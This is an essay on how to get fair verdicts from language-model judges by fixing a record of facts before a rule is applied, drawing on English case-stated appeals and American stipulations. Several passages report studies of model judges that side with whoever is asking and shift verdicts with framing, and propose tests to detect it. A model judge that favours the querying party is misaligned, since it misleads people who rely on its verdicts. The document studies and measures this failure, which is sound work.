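# Fixing the facts before judging the breach: neutral fact statements and stipulated records for language-model judges

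## What it means to settle the facts first and judge the rule second

Settling the facts first and judging the rule second is a way to get a verdict from a language model without letting the person who tells the story decide the result. A *model judge* is a language model that receives a description of someone's conduct, or a text, and returns a verdict. The *querying party* is whoever asks the question, and may well want a particular answer. Usually one person describes a quarrel in their own words and asks who was wrong. As van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) point out in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the model then has to judge the dilemma as presented and cannot look into what the teller left out.

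The remedy has two steps. First, someone turns the accounts and the evidence into a *record* F, the set of facts on which the judge must decide. Once fixed, the record is closed to further evidence. The model judge then receives F and the rule at issue, R, and decides only whether the facts in F breach R, a step called *rule application*. Courts have long separated these two steps, sometimes assigning them to different courts.

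Some existing software already settles the facts before applying the rule. The sentencing system in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) has a component that takes only the facts that bear on one statute (in a drug case, that the substance was MDMA and weighed six grams) and a set of rules in logical form. It returns the sentencing clause that applies, or a notice that none does. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's procurement appeal board, describes a looser version in which the model could justify a draft decision only from facts and provisions already extracted from the file, because without this restriction models tended to cite irrelevant or non-existent law.

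### A 515-dollar order

Suppose a company allows its purchasing agent, who might be an employee or a piece of software, to spend up to 500 dollars on office chairs. The agent orders chairs for 480 dollars, and delivery adds 35 dollars, bringing the company's bill to 515 dollars. The company wants to undo the order, arguing that the agent went over its limit, and the seller wants the order to stand.

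The buyer says, "They lured our agent in with a price of 480 dollars and slapped on 35 for delivery when it was too late to back out. Our limit was 500 dollars and they have taken 515. It's a swindle." The seller says, "The order page listed the delivery charge right under the price, before the agent confirmed. The chairs cost 480 dollars, which is under 500, and everybody knows delivery is extra."

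Both sides accept the limit, the price, the delivery charge and the total. Apart from the indignation, they disagree only about whether the order page showed the delivery charge before the agent confirmed, and whether a limit of 500 dollars "on office chairs" includes the cost of delivering them. A log or a screenshot could answer the first question but not the second, which is about what the company's instruction means.

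### Fact, law and the mixed question

A *question of fact* concerns who did what, when, where and how, and whom to believe. The US Supreme Court described such facts as "a recital of external events and the credibility of their narrators", a passage the Ninth Circuit repeated in *Paul K. Imbler, Petitioner-appellee, v. State of California, Respondent-appellant* (1970). Whether the delivery charge was on the page and whether the buyer is a reliable witness to it are both questions of fact, so both belong to step one.

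A *question of law* asks what the rule means or which test is right. The answer carries over to other cases. If the 500-dollar limit includes delivery for one order of chairs, it includes delivery for the next order too.

A *mixed question* asks whether settled facts meet a legal standard, for instance whether conduct was "insulting" or "reasonable". A 1997 Supreme Court of Canada judgment, quoted by the legal-research company Alexi, distinguishes the three kinds of question in the same way: questions of law are about the correct test, questions of fact are about what happened between the parties, and mixed questions are about whether what happened satisfies the test. In *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* (2026), Jon O. Newman, a senior US appeals judge, says the word "mixed" misleads people because the fact and the law stay distinct. He explains that US federal courts mostly use the phrase to mean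 applying the law to the facts.

Mann's *Justices approve deferential review of bankruptcy-court determinations on "insider" status* (2018) describes a bankruptcy case that shows how much can remain in dispute after everyone has accepted the facts. A retired surgeon paid $5,000 for a debt of about $2.75 million that a bankrupt company owed to its owner. He then voted, as a creditor, for the company's reorganisation plan. A bank objected that his romantic relationship with an executive of the company made him an "insider". By the time the case reached the US Supreme Court, nobody contested who had done what, but the parties still disagreed about whether the surgeon and the executive had dealt at arm's length, as strangers would. The bankruptcy court had found that they had, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that appeals courts should defer to that kind of finding because reaching it was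 mostly factual work.

Newman doubts this reasoning. He argues that applying a broad standard to the facts gives the standard a more particular meaning, however many facts a court has to sift, and that this "sounds like a legal task". The Supreme Court conceded in 1985 that the choice of label sometimes depends as much on how to divide work between courts as on analysis.

For a model judge, too, what matters in practice is who answers the mixed question. Whoever writes the record should not answer it in passing. If the sentence "the seller concealed the delivery charge" goes into F, its writer has already judged the seller, and the model judge has little left to do. Writing "the delivery charge first appeared on the page after the agent confirmed" leaves the judging to step two. But a writer who removes every evaluative word may also remove something that happened, such as a threat in an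 email that the record now lists as "a further message".

The two steps also depend on each other more than the scheme suggests. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes a continuous back-and-forth in which the rule determines which evidence is relevant and new evidence can change which rule applies. The chair purchase is an example. If the limit excludes delivery, the agent spent 480 dollars, and what the page showed doesn't matter. If the limit includes delivery and the charge was on the page, the agent agreed to 515 dollars and went over. If the limit includes delivery and the charge came later, the agent agreed to 480 dollars and the company received a bill for 515. Whether the agent "spent" more than 500 is then a mixed question that stays open even when every fact is settled. So the writer of F has to know R to know which facts to look for, and a judge who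 finds a gap in F needs a way to send the record back, or at least to refuse to guess.

### A verdict that does not depend on who asks

The scheme implies a test. With F and R fixed, the verdict must not change with the querying party. Write J(F, R, q) for the verdict that the model judge returns when party q asks. For any two parties q and q′, the test requires that

J(F, R, q) = J(F, R, q′).

In the chair case, the tester would submit the same record, spending limit and question ("Did the order exceed the limit?") twice, changing only one sentence, from "I am the buyer" to "I am the seller". The judge fails if it finds a breach for the buyer but not for the seller.

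The most obvious cause of failure is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to favour the views or interests of the person it is answering. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers measure different things as sycophancy, from agreeing with factual errors to endorsing a user's conduct in a private quarrel. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested one of the simplest forms by giving seven small models multiple-choice questions with a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", where the user's choice was always wrong. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, and the rate hardly changed when the user claimed expertise.

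A *framing effect* is a change of verdict caused by wording or perspective while the facts stay the same. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from sycophancy, in which the model yields to social pressure. In a framing effect, the model reasons from an assumption in the question. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants to bring a small-claims case against a national chain and does not know which office to name. The model answers yes when asked whether this is a question about courts, and also when asked whether it is a question about consumer matters, although the benchmark accepts only the first label. In the chairs example, "I'm the buyer, and I think the agent overspent" invites sycophancy, while "Did the hidden charge break the limit?" carries the same frame no matter who asks.

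Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran a similar test. They had each model judge 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The model judged each conflict twice, once as told by the original poster and once as told by the other party, and a pair counted as sycophantic if the model cleared the teller both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 82.3% of pairs through its programming interface and in 43.0% through its public chat page, so a result for "the model" may not hold for the product. These figures reflect more than favouritism. The two tellings differ in more than the speaker, so F is not quite fixed, and the models could only answer "at fault" or "not at fault" about the teller, so a model that blamed neither party had to clear both.

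Chance variation complicates any such comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), an older model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the same pairs of answers repeatedly. On some questions its flip rate was zero, on others as high as 46%. A single changed verdict therefore proves little. The tester has to ask many times on behalf of each party and compare how often each verdict comes up:

P(breach | F, R, q) = P(breach | F, R, q′).

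If the model finds a breach in 60 of 100 runs for the buyer and 57 of 100 for the seller, its judgments are inconsistent, but the difference is not good evidence that it favors either side.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment shows why the baseline matters. Their four models, all from 2024 and 2025, gave inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 13% of dilemmas even when nothing was changed. Trivial edits, such as a different location, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, but retelling the same dilemma from another point of view flipped 24.3%. The form of the request mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the order of verdict and explanation, or the place of the instructions in the prompt, the structured versions agreed on only 67.6% of verdicts. A fair test therefore has to keep the whole prompt the same, not just the record.

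It also has to leave the wording of F unchanged. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if two paraphrases can legitimately be read differently, different answers to them are not a sign of failure. A judge can also pass the test and still be wrong. For example, a judge that never finds a breach treats buyer and seller equally but misses every real breach.

One shortcut is to withhold the querying party's identity from the model judge in step two. The judge then computes J(F, R) from the facts and the rule alone, so it can't slant its verdict to please the party asking. But the parties can still influence the verdict through F, so its fairness depends on where the record came from.

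### Agreed, verified or only reworded

Three kinds of text can serve as F, and they look much alike. A *stipulated record* contains facts that the parties have agreed to treat as true for the decision. A *verified record* contains facts that someone other than the parties has established from evidence such as logs or testimony. A *neutral restatement* gives one party's account in plain third-person wording, and its facts are neither agreed nor verified.

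| Kind of record | Who stands behind it | How the delivery charge might appear in it |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulated | Both parties | The parties agree that the order page listed the charge before the agent confirmed. |
| Verified | A third party with evidence | The server log shows that the seller's site sent the page with the charge before the agent confirmed. |
| Neutrally restated | One party | According to the buyer, the charge appeared only after the agent confirmed. |

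A stipulation settles a fact without showing that it is true. Under Singapore law, as given in LawPlayer's *Evidence Act 1893 s 60*, nobody need prove a fact that the parties agree to admit, although the court may still demand proof. Parties may concede a point because it isn't worth contesting. The buyer might accept the seller's version of the order page simply because it expects to win on the meaning of the limit. A stipulation also gives both sides a say in the facts. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the opportunity to be heard a fundamental principle of natural justice. A judge who reads only F can respect that principle only if the parties were heard before F was settled.

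A verified record does not need the parties' consent, and it can be wrong in ways that neither would notice. The log in the chair case establishes what the server sent, but not that the page loaded properly or that a software agent read the line with the charge on it.

A neutral restatement is the easiest of these texts to produce, since one person or one model can write it from a single account in seconds. It can remove some of what sways a model judge, such as insults and pleading, but it cannot make the account true. "They slapped on another 35 when it was too late to back out" and "the seller added a delivery charge of 35 dollars after confirmation" are both false if the order page showed the charge all along. The calm version may even do more harm, because it no longer sounds like an interested party. Keeping the words "according to the buyer" helps, as long as the judge does not treat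 the buyer's story as established. The grading instructions in *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy, penalize a reply that "ratifies the user's self-story as settled truth".

A restatement should have *fidelity*, which means it keeps every material fact of the original account and adds nothing. Fidelity concerns only how well the restatement matches that account, so a faithful version of the buyer's story still lacks whatever only the seller could have supplied.

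A heading also does not turn a disputed record into a stipulated one. In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarise insurance disputes for a human judge, with a section for the facts on which both parties agree. In one case, the owner of a vehicle had insured it on 19 December 2002 and said thieves took it on 23 December. The insurer said the theft took place on 18 December, the day before the cover began. The claim depended on the date of the theft, but the model listed both versions under "Facts Agreed by Both Parties".

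## An English court states a case: the Wimbledon protest in Brutus v Cozens

When the parties dispute the facts, someone else has to settle them. In England and Wales, magistrates' courts do this for less serious crimes. They hear the witnesses, decide what happened and give a verdict. A party who thinks the magistrates got the law wrong can ask them to write a *case stated*, a document that sets out the facts they found and puts a legal question to the High Court. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 52E* describes such an appeal as one in which the lower court specifies a set of facts and the higher court decides how the law applies to them. In the notation used above, the magistrates supply F and the High Court works out J(F, R).

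The English criminal appeal system has long favoured appeals on law over appeals on fact. The Law Commission's *Criminal Appeals* (2025), a consultation summary from the independent body that recommends changes to the law, traces this preference to the principle that a trial is the best way to establish facts.

### From the verdict to the document

Section 111 of the *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980* lets any party to the proceedings, or anyone else "aggrieved" by the decision, ask the magistrates to state a case on the ground that the decision was wrong in law or went beyond the court's powers. A prosecutor can therefore use it against an acquittal. The applicant must apply within 21 days, and no court can extend that deadline. Applying ends any right to appeal to the Crown Court, which would hear the evidence afresh, so a defendant who disputes both the facts and the law has to choose between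 the two routes.

Part 35 of *The Criminal Procedure Rules* (2025) sets out what happens next. The applicant writes to the court and the other parties, identifying the decision, proposing a question of law and giving grounds. The other parties have ten business days to comment. The magistrates then have fifteen business days to decide whether to state a case, and they need not hold a hearing. They must give written reasons if they refuse.

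The Act allows magistrates to refuse an application that they consider "frivolous", unless it comes from the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser. The court being challenged therefore decides first whether there will be a record, though the High Court can overrule a refusal and order the magistrates to state a case. Garden Court Chambers' *High Court Dismisses DPP’s Appeal Against Acquittal of Protestors* describes a case in which the Chief Magistrate dismissed charges against people who had called the politician Iain Duncan Smith "Tory Scum" outside his party's conference. The Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP) tried to appeal, but the attempt was refused as frivolous, and a High Court challenge to that refusal also failed.

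If the magistrates agree to state a case, the court sends the parties a draft within fifteen business days. The magistrates' legal adviser normally prepares it. The Crown Court can also state a case, but there the applicant writes the first draft. In either court, the draft must contain:

- the decision under challenge
- the question of law or jurisdiction for the High Court
- a short summary of the nature and history of the proceedings
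- the court's relevant findings of fact
- the relevant contentions of the parties

The draft must normally leave out the evidence. If magistrates had tried the dispute over the office chairs, they would state in the draft that the order page showed the delivery charge before the agent confirmed, without reproducing the server log or the buyer's testimony. The exception is when the High Court is asked whether the magistrates had enough evidence to find a particular fact. The draft must then identify that finding and summarise only the evidence behind it.

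The parties then have fifteen business days to comment on the draft or propose a revised one, with copies to everyone, and the court has another fifteen to issue the final version. Because a party can object to a finding but not veto it, the record is verified rather than stipulated, even if the parties accept every word.

This verification is unusual, though, because the magistrates who verify the facts have already given a verdict on them and now have to defend it. If they want to protect their decision, they could word the findings to make it look inevitable, or leave out an awkward finding. The losing side can complain during the exchange of drafts, and the High Court can send the case back for amendment.

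Otherwise the High Court can reverse, affirm or amend the decision, or return the matter to the magistrates with its opinion. In one case, which led to a 2024 judgment listed by ICLR, a publisher of law reports, the High Court allowed a prosecutor's appeal against an acquittal and directed the magistrates to convict. But it does not hear the witnesses again or decide which of them to believe. It accepts the magistrates' findings unless it is asked whether the evidence could support them.

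### A whistle on court 2

At the 1971 Wimbledon tennis championships, Dennis Brutus, a South African poet who campaigned against apartheid, walked onto court 2 during a match. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Brutus v Cozens* (1972), a law firm's note on the case, he blew a whistle and handed out leaflets, and several other people came on with banners and placards. The incident lasted two or three minutes and ended when he was forcibly removed.

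The charge was insulting behaviour likely to cause a breach of the peace, under section 5 of the Public Order Act 1936. The magistrates found that the behaviour was not insulting and dismissed the charge. The prosecutor then asked them to state a case for the High Court. In substance, the question was whether the magistrates had gone wrong in law on the facts they had set out.

A Divisional Court, a High Court bench of two or more judges, held that they had. It treated behaviour as insulting if it affronted other people and showed disrespect or contempt for their rights, in a way likely to arouse resentment or protest. Stopping a match in front of a crowd fitted that description, so the court sent the case back to the magistrates. Brutus appealed to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

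The Lords restored the magistrates' decision in July 1972. Lord Reid, in the leading speech, said that the meaning of an ordinary English word "is not a question of law". Parliament had not used "insulting" in any special sense, so the magistrates had to decide, as a matter of fact, whether the word in its everyday use covered what Brutus had done. Lord Reid did not think they needed a definition, because "an ordinary sensible man knows an insult when he sees or hears it." A higher court could overturn their decision only if no tribunal that knew ordinary English could reasonably have reached it.

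One good reason for this is that a definition can change the rule it is meant to explain. Someone who pushes to the front of a queue shows disrespect for other people's rights and makes them angry, but few people would call that an insult. It might well have counted as one under the Divisional Court's test. Lord Parker, a former Lord Chief Justice, had made a similar point in *Bryan v Robinson* (1960): "Somebody may be annoyed by behaviour which is not insulting behaviour."

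The ruling makes it hard to separate facts cleanly from the rule. "Insulting" is a word in the rule, so under the scheme described so far, the record should state only that Brutus blew a whistle and handed out leaflets, and whoever applies the rule should decide whether that was insulting. The Lords gave both tasks to the magistrates. When the case reached the High Court, F already contained the finding that "the behaviour was not insulting", and the court only had to decide whether a reasonable tribunal could have made that finding.

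Letting the people who find the facts decide what counts as "insulting" has an advantage. They heard the witnesses, and whether a remark is insulting can depend on a tone of voice that no written summary preserves. But two benches could hear about identical protests and reach opposite verdicts, and the High Court might have to leave both standing. Somebody planning a protest would then have trouble finding out in advance whether it was a crime.

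Later judges have sometimes left magistrates less freedom over ordinary words. In 2006 the Lords considered whether a man had left "grossly offensive" messages when he made racist phone calls to his member of Parliament. They accepted that this was a question of fact, but still disagreed with the magistrates, who had found that the messages were not grossly offensive. Out-Law reports that the court's test was whether a message was likely to cause gross offence to the people it was about, judged by "reasonably enlightened, but not perfectionist, contemporary standards". Magistrates can't apply that test mechanically, but it identifies whose reaction matters, which Lord Reid did not do for "insulting".

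For a model judge, Brutus suggests another way to divide the work. Whoever establishes the facts also decides whether they amount to an insult, and the model checks only whether a reasonable person could have reached that decision. This is a much easier task for the model, but it needs a test for telling a debatable decision from an unreasonable one. The Lords had supplied that test 17 years earlier, in a tax case.

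### When only one verdict is possible

In 1946 Harold Bairstow, a director of a leather company, and Fred Harrison, who worked for a spinning firm, bought a complete spinning plant for £12,000. They never meant to use it. Bairstow had looked for buyers before completing the purchase, and a week afterwards he sold one section for £15,000. The rest was sold in several lots over about the next fifteen months. They made a profit of £18,225, and owed income tax on it if the deal was a "trade", which the statute defined to include an "adventure or concern in the nature of trade".

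The General Commissioners, the local tribunal that heard tax appeals, decided that the deal was "an isolated case and not taxable". The tax inspector asked them to state a case for the High Court. The judge sent it back and told them to consider whether the deal might be an adventure in the nature of trade even though it was isolated. The Commissioners heard legal argument and replied in one sentence that it was not. A second High Court judge and the Court of Appeal refused to interfere because they regarded the answer as a pure finding of fact.

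The House of Lords reversed the Commissioners in *Edwards (Inspector of Taxes) v Bairstow* (1955). Viscount Simonds quoted their whole statement of facts and said that he had read and re-read it, trying to uphold them, but had found nothing in it to support their conclusion. The statement included a finding that the men's "sole purpose in the transaction was to sell the plant at a profit".

Simonds separated the primary facts, meaning the events themselves, from the conclusion that the Commissioners drew from them. He noted that the conclusion could aptly have begun with the word "therefore". He still called it an inference of fact, but only on the assumption that the Commissioners had understood what the law means by trade. If their conclusion made no sense on that assumption, the court had to reject the assumption.

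Lord Radcliffe said that a court may overturn such a conclusion if the case stated shows on its face that the tribunal misunderstood the law. It may also do so if no one "acting judicially and properly instructed as to the relevant law" could have reached that conclusion from the facts found. The court must then assume that the tribunal made a legal mistake, even if none is visible. Radcliffe preferred to say that the "true and only reasonable conclusion" contradicts the decision. He disliked the more common phrase "no evidence", because many facts are neutral on their own and get their significance from the facts around them.

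One can write the rule compactly. Let V(F, R) be the set of verdicts that a reasonable tribunal with a correct understanding of R could reach on the facts F. A higher court that finds no legal mistake in the tribunal's reasons overturns its verdict v only if

v ∉ V(F, R).

In the spinning-plant case, the only member of V was "trade", and the Commissioners had chosen something else. In Brutus, the magistrates' answer was in V, so it did not matter whether the judges would have chosen it. As Radcliffe put it, the court "is not a second opinion, where there is reasonable ground for the first".

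Radcliffe said that the meaning of "trade" was a question of law, while Reid said that the meaning of "insulting" was not. One possible explanation is that only "trade" had a statutory definition, though that definition itself used the word "trade". In practice the difference is smaller than it seems, because both judges left a wide range of cases between the extremes to the tribunal that found the facts. Radcliffe also said that the law gives no precise definition of trade and only marks the limits within which a tribunal can decide either way. Reid allowed a court to reject a use of "insulting" that no reasonable speaker of English would accept.

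The test is still in use. *BIM20075*, a page of HM Revenue and Customs' internal tax manual, treats the spinning-plant case as the leading authority on when courts may interfere with the findings of the tribunals that replaced the Commissioners.

However, it would not catch a sycophantic model judge. Suppose V contains both "breach" and "no breach", and the model returns whichever one the querying party wants. Each verdict is reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who sees one case at a time will uphold them all. Only the comparison between querying parties described earlier would reveal the bias. V is most likely to have more than one member on mixed questions, so those questions also give a model the most opportunity to be sycophantic.

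Part of the Commissioners' document sounds like the taxpayers' own account of a plan that had gone wrong. The Commissioners wrote that an export company's failure to buy the rest of the plant "left them no alternative but to sell that remainder in whatever market they could." This wording makes two men who had bought machinery to resell it look like reluctant sellers. But in the same document the Commissioners recorded the dates, the prices, the search for buyers and the purpose of the deal, and those findings were enough for the Lords to reach the opposite conclusion.

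The Commissioners' decision might have survived if they had written only that two men with no experience of the machinery business once bought and sold a plant, because the Lords would have had far fewer facts on which to overturn it. So a rule that the judge must accept the facts as stated works only if the author is required to state enough of them. Anyone drafting a record can use Simonds's "therefore" as a check. It would show, for instance, that "the seller concealed the charge" is a conclusion. An author who wants to keep that sentence should label it as a conclusion and state the underlying events next to it.

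### Asking before deciding

In all these cases the tribunal stated the case after it had decided. In a *consultative case stated*, a court, tribunal or minister asks for an opinion on a point of law and then uses the answer to decide. The decision-maker can start this procedure without any request from the parties, whereas the appeal starts with a dissatisfied party.

The Ministry of Justice's practice direction covers both kinds. A minister or tribunal that refers a question without a request must send the stated case to anyone whom the court's decision may affect, and must file the papers with the court. When a case comes from a minister or tribunal, the court may amend it, return it for amendment or draw inferences of fact from the facts stated. Even when the record is closed, the court can therefore infer facts that are not spelled out in it.

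Asking the higher court before reaching a verdict removes one source of bias, because the author of the record has no verdict to defend yet. But the question may turn out not to matter. A tribunal might ask whether a spending limit includes delivery, wait months for the answer, and then find that the seller never charged for delivery. The tribunal avoids this by settling the facts before it asks, which makes the procedure slower but gives the higher court a real dispute to decide.

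### The proposal to abolish it

In February 2025 the Law Commission proposed simplifying appeals from magistrates' courts to the High Court by abolishing the case stated. According to Mondaq's *Criminal appeals reform*, the proposal would let people challenge a decision for legal error or procedural unfairness through a more flexible route. At present they have to choose between the Crown Court, the case stated and judicial review, in which the High Court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* discusses these routes under the heading "A Complex Appeals Process".

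The timetable in the Criminal Procedure Rules gives some idea of the burden. An applicant has 21 days to ask the court to state a case. Commenting on the application, deciding on it, drafting the case, commenting on the draft and finalising it can take up to another 70 business days. The High Court may therefore wait about 17 weeks to receive the case, and the court stating it can extend most of these limits.

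Lawyers' groups commented more on the route to the High Court than on the document. The Criminal Bar Association's *CBA Response to the Law Commission Consultation ‘Criminal Appeals’* (2025) supports keeping a direct appeal to the higher courts on points of law, alongside the appeal to the Crown Court, because it makes the law more certain and helps it develop. The Birmingham Law Society's *Response to the Law Commission Consultation Paper on Criminal Appeals* (2025) sees no need to abolish judicial review, which in its view also clarifies the law for other cases. Neither argument depends on keeping the case stated in its present form, since a simpler appeal could serve the same purposes.

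Section 111 was still in force in August 2026. Any replacement will need another way to tell the High Court which facts the magistrates found. Magistrates' courts have traditionally kept no transcript, and a transcript would show only what the witnesses said, not which of them the magistrates believed. Written reasons could work if the magistrates set out their findings separately from their conclusions.

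## An American case turns on a stipulation: Christian Legal Society v. Martinez

Parties can stipulate the facts instead of having a court find them. In the United States, their lawyers draft numbered paragraphs, argue over the wording, then sign and file the result.

In 2010 the US Supreme Court decided a dispute between a public law school and a Christian student group. Both sides had stipulated the school's membership rule for student groups. The group later tried to attack a different version of the rule, but five of the nine justices refused to let it.

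### What a party gives up by signing

In *Christian Legal Soc. Chapter v. Martinez*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2010) described stipulation as an exchange in which each party is entitled to have the court treat the agreed facts as established, and in return loses the right to contradict them. She quoted a legal encyclopedia's rule that a party may not later deny an agreed fact, or argue on appeal that the agreement left out a material one. The ban on raising omissions is probably harsher, because a party can usually spot a false sentence before signing but may not notice a missing fact. A stipulation also overrides whatever the parties said earlier in their pleadings, the formal statements of claim and defence.

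Judges usually accept these agreements. As early as 1881, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court can act on conceded facts as it can on evidence. But the agreement has to state facts, because even when both sides accept the evidence as genuine, someone still has to work out what happened. In *Glenn v. Fant* (1890), the parties submitted an agreed statement with permission to consult the exhibits, and the Court held that this could not stand in for a finding of facts.

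A party that regrets a stipulation has to get the other side's consent or ask the court for release. Under the U.S. Tax Court's *Rule 91. Stipulations for Trial*, a judge may let a party change or contradict a stipulation "if justice requires". The rule does not define the phrase, which presumably covers a mistyped date but not second thoughts about strategy.

### Why the parties cannot agree on the law

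In the notation above, the parties can agree on F but not on what R means. The standard case is *Swift & Co. v. Hocking Valley Railway*, from 1917. Swift, a Chicago meat packer, had a warehouse beside a railway in Athens, Ohio, and shipped goods there in its own railway cars. The railway charged a dollar a day for each car that stood loaded for more than two days. Swift refused to pay, arguing that it owned the cars and that they stood on its "private track".

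Two days after the trial court heard this argument, the lawyers for both sides stipulated that the track was Swift's private track. They did so only to have the judgment reviewed, and Ohio's appeal courts accepted the stipulation. But the railway had attached its agreement with Swift to its claim. The agreement showed that the railway owned the land, controlled the switch at all times, and let Swift use the site for $30 a year, and that either side could end the arrangement with 30 days' notice.

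Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Supreme Court, found the stipulation invalid on either of two readings. If the lawyers were agreeing on the legal effect of the document, that was a question of law, and their agreement could not bind a court. If they were asking the Court to assume facts that the record showed to be untrue, they were presenting a fictitious case, and courts decide only real disputes. He therefore treated the stipulation as having no effect. Swift lost because its whole argument assumed that the track was private.

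"Private track" is a conclusion, like "the seller concealed the charge" in the dispute over the office chairs, even though it sounds like a plain description. The buyer and the seller could stipulate what the order page showed and when, but under *Swift* they could not expect the judge to accept a stipulation that the order "exceeded the limit."

The usual reason for the rule is that a ruling on the law also affects people who never agreed to the stipulation. The next company with a warehouse beside a railway would be bound by whatever the lawyers in the earlier case had found convenient. IMLA's *Stipulations of law*, a note from an association of lawyers for local governments, collects American decisions to this effect. In one from 1984, a federal appeals court warned parties not to assume that it would "follow blindly an incorrect interpretation of the law".

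Lawson (2010) argues in *Stipulating the Law* that courts should give parties more control over the law applied to their case. He says the objections assume that a court's main job is to declare the law, when it could equally be to resolve the dispute in front of it. On that view, a ruling based on agreed law need not count for much in later cases, and outsiders would have less to fear from it. Judges also apply the rule against stipulating the law less strictly than they state it. In a 2010 case about the regulation of accountants, all the parties agreed that the president cannot dismiss members of the Securities and Exchange Commission at will, and the Supreme Court decided the case on that assumption. Four justices strongly objected to taking that point of law for granted.

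### One law school, three versions of its rule

Hastings College of the Law, in San Francisco, gave registered student groups money for events, space on notice boards, a place at the student fair and the use of its name. In September 2004 a chapter of the Christian Legal Society applied for registration. The chapter required members to sign a statement of faith and excluded anyone who engaged in "unrepentant homosexual conduct". Hastings rejected the application, citing the religion and sexual orientation provisions of its written Nondiscrimination Policy. The society sued the following month, arguing that Hastings had violated its freedom of speech, association and religion.

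Under the legal test, R, a public school that opens a programme to student groups may set conditions for joining it. The conditions must be reasonable and *viewpoint neutral*, which means they may not favour some opinions over others. Whether a condition is neutral depends heavily on its exact terms, and Hastings described its condition differently as the case went on.

| Version of the rule | Where it appeared | May a Democratic club exclude Republicans? | May a Christian club exclude non-Christians? |
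|---|---|---|---|
| Written Nondiscrimination Policy | Refusal of the society's application, 2004 | Yes, on the dissent's reading | No |
| "All-comers" rule | Dean's testimony, July 2005; joint stipulation, December 2005 | No | No |
| All-comers rule that allows conditions unrelated to status or beliefs, such as dues and attendance | Hastings' Supreme Court brief, March 2010 | No | No |

In paragraph 18 of the joint stipulation, both sides agreed that Hastings required registered groups to let any student join or seek office, "regardless of [her] status or beliefs". Their example, shown in the table, was that the Hastings Democratic Caucus could not bar students with Republican beliefs.

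The justices do not explain in their opinions why the society signed the stipulation. It may have thought that such a sweeping rule would be easy to attack, and in the Supreme Court it called the rule "frankly absurd". But by then it also wanted the justices to review the written policy, which, it argued, let political clubs but not religious ones insist on shared beliefs. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, *Christian Legal Society Chapter v. Martinez*, Justice Anthony Kennedy told the lawyers that there was a "problem of the stipulation" and asked them, "What is the case that we have here?"

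The majority decided the case on the all-comers rule stated in paragraph 18. Ginsburg called the society's argument an "unseemly attempt to escape from the stipulation". The society had affirmed the rule in its briefs to both lower courts, and had told the Supreme Court that the material facts were undisputed when it asked for a hearing. Testimony from the dean and the director of student services also supported the stipulation. Ginsburg thought it made no difference when the rule began, because the society wanted only a declaration and an order about the future.

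With F fixed in this way, neutrality was easy to decide. A rule that makes every group accept everyone is, Justice Ginsburg wrote, "textbook viewpoint neutral". She also found the rule reasonable, partly because all students paid the fees that funded the groups. The society lost by five votes to four.

### What else was in the file

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that the society was bound by the stipulation but objected that the majority read too much into it. In December 2005 the parties stipulated, in the present tense, that Hastings "requires" groups to accept all comers. They did not stipulate that this was the rule in the autumn of 2004, or that Hastings had rejected the society because of it. Other paragraphs of the same stipulation stated that the school had cited the written policy at the time.

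The evidence about the earlier period looked bad for Hastings. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, in May 2005, Hastings admitted that political, social and cultural groups could choose members "dedicated to a particular set of ideals or beliefs". The dean testified two months later, and Hastings could not produce a document from before that testimony that mentioned the all-comers rule. Hastings required groups to submit their bylaws for approval. It had registered an anti-abortion group that limited voting membership to students committed to its mission, and a Latino group, La Raza, that limited voting membership to "students of Raza background". Of the more than 60 groups that applied, Hastings had rejected only the society.

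Ginsburg replied that the May 2005 answer, read in context, meant only that the school's policies applied equally to all groups, and that the stipulation overrode it anyway. Her reply resolves the contradiction as a matter of procedure, but it doesn't establish what Hastings was doing in 2004.

Her point about timing holds if the only question is whether Hastings may apply an all-comers rule next year, since it then hardly matters when the rule began. But the society also argued that the rule was a pretext, a neutral rule that the school had adopted to justify an exclusion it had already made for other reasons. The dates are crucial to that argument, and the stipulation gave none for the start of the rule. Alito thought the evidence of pretext overwhelming. The majority declined to consider the argument because neither lower court had done so, and sent it back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal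 appeals court for the western states, to consider if the society had preserved it.

Kennedy, whose vote the majority needed, wrote separately that "given the stipulation" there was no basis for alleging that the school had designed its rule to discriminate by subterfuge. This seems to read too much into the stipulation. Paragraph 18 describes what the rule required, and two parties can agree on that while disagreeing about why the school adopted it. Kennedy also wrote that the case should probably be decided differently if someone showed that the policy was meant to favour some views over others.

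The society never got to show pretext. In *Christian Legal Soc. v. Wu* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that it had not raised the issue in its opening brief and, as Courthouse News reported, had "simply failed to raise this issue the first time around". It was at least arguable that the society had raised it, because Alito had cited passages in its earlier briefs complaining that Hastings routinely registered groups that selected members by belief. SCOTUSblog's *CLS’s legal woes continue* (2010) observed that the society had lost one argument through the way it tried the case and had now lost the other on a second legal complication.

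The choice of description could have changed the outcome. On a record containing the all-comers rule, the school won five to four. On a record containing the written policy, the four dissenters would have ruled for the society, while Justice John Paul Stevens, who joined the majority, wrote that he would still have ruled for the school. The other four justices in the majority did not say how they would have ruled, and the society would have needed only one of their votes. It might not have got one, but on the all-comers record it had no chance of a fifth vote unless it could prove pretext.

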